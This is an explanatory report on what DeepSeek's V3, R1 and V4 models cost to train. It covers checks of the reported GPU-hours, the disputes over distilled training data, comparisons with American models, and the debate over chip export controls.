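DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, a few weeks after V3. R1 starts from V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. V3's post-training also used answers from an internal version of R1.

DeepSeek tested the effect of those answers on its older model, V2.5. The score on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 31.1 to 37.4. Some of V3's strength in these subjects therefore comes from a model whose cost does not appear in the table.

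The first version of the R1 paper gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding it because publishing it would show that the company had more GPUs than it admitted. DeepSeek published the cost in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The supplement lists three costs, all calculated at $2 per H800 GPU-hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
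|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: 512 GPUs for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: 512 GPUs for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero is an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without example answers. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's output to prepare the first examples for R1. Jacobs says in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* that training R1 took 80 hours on 512 chips, which accounts for only $82,000 of the $294,000 total.

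The $294,000 covers only turning V3-Base into a reasoning model. Anyone starting from scratch would have to train V3-Base first, so the comparable cost of R1 is about $5.9 million. News stories that compared $294,000 with the cost of entire American models left out 95 percent of the computing. Like V3's figure, the $294,000 excludes earlier research. Jacobs notes that DeepSeek ran early experiments with smaller models on A100 chips, but the table includes only H800 hours.

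The disclosure does not support the suspicion about hidden GPUs, since 512 GPUs is a quarter of the number that trained V3. If the internal version of R1 took about as much computing as the released one, including it would add roughly 5 percent to V3's $5.576 million. That figure also leaves out the experiments behind both models, which are a much larger omission.

### The allegation about OpenAI's data

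Patel and colleagues also wrote that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, can pass on abilities that were expensive to develop. OpenAI's terms of service forbid competitors to do this with its models. If DeepSeek did it on a large scale, V3's low cost would depend partly on research that OpenAI paid for, although the GPU-hours would stay the same.

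According to Jacobs, DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that V3's training data contained "a significant number" of responses written by OpenAI's models, but said that these came from ordinary web pages it had collected and were included incidentally. This is plausible, because people had posted a great deal of ChatGPT's output online by 2024. Lambert had made the same point earlier, adding that such text is hard to filter out and that a developer may not want to remove it if it improves the model. Outsiders cannot easily check DeepSeek's explanation, because the company has released the model but not its training text.

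By 2026 the dispute had spread to other companies. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. That accusation concerns Claude, so it does not settle how OpenAI's text got into V3's training data.

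## Testing the GPU-hours and the comparisons with other models

Most critics of the $5.576 million figure accept the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, but DeepSeek is the only source for them. After the company released R1 in January 2025, some people suspected that it had understated the hours or misrepresented the cost. Outsiders cannot inspect the training logs, but they can check whether the GPUs could have done the work in the reported time.

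### Could the GPUs have done the work?

V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per activated parameter per token. Over the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU. If DeepSeek had left out many hours, the calculated speed would be implausibly close to the chip's theoretical maximum.

The maximum depends on the number format and the version of the chip. Nvidia sells this generation as a plug-in card (PCIe) and as a faster module (SXM) for servers with high-speed links between GPUs.

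| Maximum used for comparison | Trillion FLOP a second | V3's utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| SXM, FP8 | 1,979 | 17% |
| PCIe, FP8 | 1,500 | 23% |
| SXM, BF16 | 989 | 35% |

Epoch AI (2025) did this calculation soon after R1's release and got 23 percent, because it assumed that DeepSeek had PCIe cards. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes servers whose eight GPUs are connected by NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast connections, and Zhao and colleagues state that the chips are SXM modules. With that correction, Epoch AI's method gives 17 percent.

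The correction strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that the hours are "if anything high" for a model of this design. At the full FP8 speed of the SXM chip, pre-training would have taken 460,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times as many. A figure of 600,000 would have been hard to believe, because the GPUs would have had to run at 77 percent of their maximum speed.

Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 39 percent, rather than 17, for the same performance because they compare V3's speed with the lower BF16 maximum and count the part of attention that the 6-FLOP rule ignores, which raises the speed to 385 trillion FLOP a second. V3 used both BF16 and FP8, so the fairest maximum lies between the maximums for those formats. If attention ran at BF16 speed and everything else at FP8 speed, the maximum would be about 1,770 trillion FLOP a second and V3's utilisation about 22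 percent.

Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had been so expensive, and thought the likely reason was the traffic between GPUs. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which has to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to about 10²⁰ bytes over all of pre-training. The network between servers carries about 50 gigabytes a second per GPU, so moving this data would take about 11 days. Sending the experts' outputs back and running the backward pass add similar transfers. Epoch AI concluded that without countermeasures, the traffic alone could easily take longer than the entire run.

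DeepSeek's countermeasures make the reported time feasible. It sent tokens to the experts at 1 byte per number, returned the results at 2 bytes, and limited each token to four servers. With those settings, Epoch AI's method gives about 17 days of transfers for both passes together. DeepSeek's own estimate is higher, but it still fits within 54 days because the transfers overlap with the arithmetic.

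DeepSeek-V3's training speed is also ordinary, since Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B averaged about the same number of FLOP per GPU-hour using 16-bit arithmetic.

A measurement of training speed by another organisation would be stronger evidence than the throughput Zhao and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own cluster. DeepSeek has made such a measurement easier by publishing the model's design and its software for 8-bit matrix multiplication and communication between experts.

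### What the check cannot detect

The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of training tokens, which outsiders cannot verify. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, made this point in a footnote to his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, although he took DeepSeek's figure at face value. Anyone can count the released model's parameters, but not the tokens used to train it. If DeepSeek had used 30 trillion tokens and 5.4 million GPU-hours but reported half of each, the calculated utilisation would still be 17 percent.

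There is no particular sign that DeepSeek misreported the amount of training data. Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this size, and Meta and Alibaba reported similar amounts for theirs. Some people doubted the reported GPU-hours because V3 was so much better than Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute to train. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's newer design and perhaps to better data.

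The calculation shows only that the reported run was physically possible and not suspiciously efficient. It cannot reveal an earlier full-size run that DeepSeek abandoned, or any other work outside the final training run.

Some of the suspicion came from reports that DeepSeek had access to tens of thousands of GPUs, about 50,000 by SemiAnalysis's estimate. But a company can own 50,000 GPUs and train a model on 2,048 of them while the rest do other work. Using a larger cluster would not have changed the cost much either. If DeepSeek had used 10,240 GPUs at the same efficiency, the run would have taken about 11 days instead of 57, for the same number of GPU-hours.

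### How the figure became a comparison with billions

DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure in December 2024, but most of the public attention came after it released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value. A popular explanation was that a small Chinese company had spent a few million dollars to match what American companies had spent billions on, so the world might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

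That comparison is between one training run and the budgets of whole companies. The estimated $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 is about 900 times V3's reported cost, but it covers a year of experiments and every model the company was working on. Amodei compared the companies' total resources. He reasoned that if DeepSeek had 50,000 GPUs, they would have cost around $1 billion, and its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs.

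Many people also mistook the figure for the cost of R1. Epoch AI complained that public discussion frequently confused V3's pre-training with the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek had not yet published R1's cost, so Epoch AI estimated it at roughly $1 million, assuming 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and about 4,000 tokens per answer. DeepSeek later reported $294,000. Epoch AI had warned that the number of questions per step was a guess and the largest source of error. Its check of V3 had a firmer basis, because DeepSeek had published the model's size and the amount of training text.

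R1's low price added to the impression that DeepSeek had a huge cost advantage. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI thought that most of this gap came from OpenAI's profit margin and that DeepSeek was selling close to cost. The price of using a model is also weak evidence of what it cost to train.

### V3 and the existing cost trend

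A fairer comparison is between V3's final run and the training of a single American model, but the leading American companies rarely publish such costs. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between about a quarter and a ninth as much. He did not give an exact number or explain which stages it covered, so the two amounts may not include the same things.

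Amodei argued that a gap of this size was normal because developers constantly find ways to reach the same results with less computing. His team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025, he guessed, the yearly factor was about 4, including improvements in hardware and in how efficiently models run on it. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should then cost a third or a quarter as much about a year later. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by enough to account for a further factor of 2 in cost. He therefore considered an eightfold difference "totally normal" and V3 "on-trend at best".

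The eightfold allowance is somewhat generous given Amodei's own dates. He describes V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, they fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Doubling this for V3's lower quality gives an allowance of 4.5 to 6.3.

Other estimates of the yearly rate lie on both sides of Amodei's guess. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a factor of 3 for algorithms and 1.3 for the computing that a dollar buys, which multiply to 3.9, just below his. A newer estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is a factor of about 6 from algorithms alone.

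Ho and colleagues first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. In their statistical model, a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and a gap of zero means a score of 50 percent. This lets them compare models with no benchmarks in common and estimate how much less compute newer models need to reach a given capability.

The table shows how much cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet a model would be if it followed each trend.

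| Yearly factor | After 7 to 10 months | Doubled for lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (earlier estimate, algorithms only) | 1.9–2.5 times | 3.8–5.0 times |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 2.2–3.2 times | 4.5–6.3 times |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8–4.5 times | 5.7–8.9 times |

V3's actual cost advantage was 3.6 to 9 times, so Amodei's conclusion holds up reasonably well at all three rates, provided V3 really was that much worse than Sonnet. Without the doubling, V3 would be ahead of the trend unless Sonnet cost close to $20 million. The doubling is the judgement of Amodei, a competitor, who called it "quite generous" to V3, but DeepSeek's own tests showed the two models roughly level.

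How V3 compares with Sonnet depends partly on which abilities count. Amodei said Sonnet was much better at real-world coding, and DeepSeek's report also puts V3 slightly behind Sonnet on engineering tasks, though ahead in mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to do better on a leading coding benchmark than their general capability would predict, so a single scale can miss some of Sonnet's strengths. The comparison also depends on the version of Sonnet. Anthropic released an improved version under the same name in October 2024, and its lead over the June version on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about three and a half months of frontier progress.

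The sixfold rate may be too high for this comparison. Such an estimate rises if some of the older models were trained with far more compute than they needed for their level of ability, as Llama 3.1 405B seems to have been.

On either reading, the gap between V3 and a comparable American model was less than tenfold, not a factor of hundreds. The gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B was about elevenfold.

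### V4 and its unpublished cost

DeepSeek did not publish comparable figures for its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on two models released that April, gives no GPU-hours, cost or number of chips. The report gives the models' sizes and the amounts of text they were trained on, which are enough to estimate the training arithmetic with the 6-FLOP rule.

| Model | Activated parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Pre-training FLOP |
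|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much arithmetic as V3's. At V3's speed and the same $2 per GPU-hour, it would have needed 7.9 million H800 GPU-hours and cost about $16 million. The true figure could be quite different, because DeepSeek has not said which chips it used and the 6-FLOP rule leaves out the extra attention work on sequences of up to a million tokens.

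V4's training was also less smooth. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for V3, but with V4 it had sudden jumps in the loss and had to return to earlier saved versions. One remedy slowed training by about 20 percent while it was switched on, although DeepSeek says the overall effect was negligible because it used the remedy only when needed.

For post-training, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained the final model to imitate them. A total that covered only the final model would leave out the training of the specialists. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) also relays a report by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr of a serious training failure in mid-2025, which such a total would omit too.

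Investors reacted differently this time. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4 percent around the release, according to a newsletter article also titled *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Amodei argued in 2025 that cheaper training leads companies to build better models rather than buy fewer chips, and DeepSeek's own infrastructure spending has since risen steeply.

### The export-control argument

People used V3's cost to argue about American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Opponents of the restrictions saw a strong model trained on weakened chips for under $6 million as a sign that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Amodei wrote his essay to rebut that view. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and supports strict controls.

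His main argument is that the controls were never meant to stop a run of V3's size. He thinks smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, so the controls can't keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, but that hiding $100 billion would be very hard. He expected that building AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If V3 was on the normal cost trend, the companies with the most chips would apply the same efficiencies and stay ahead.

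Amodei also thought that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because the company already had plenty of chips. Zhao and colleagues give the controls a larger role. They explain that several features of V3 compensate for the H800's slow links. They also designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The controls therefore seem to have encouraged some of the efficient engineering and limited the size of the cluster.

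Falling costs make it harder to restrict a fixed level of AI ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that monitoring has to cover ever smaller amounts of computing as algorithms improve. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run that took 2,048 GPUs would need about 680 of the same chips a year later. Chip controls are better suited to slowing the largest projects than to preventing others from reaching a known level of ability.

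V4 provides some evidence about those larger projects. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek probably still trained it on Nvidia chips. 36Kr attributed V4's delays partly to moving the training software to Huawei chips. DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many users it could serve with V4-Pro. But it estimated that V4 was only 3 to 6 months behind the leading closed models, so the shortage had not obviously widened the gap since V3. ChinaTalk's writers thought V4 felt further behind. 36Kr's sources also mention a shortage of cash, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the controls caused.
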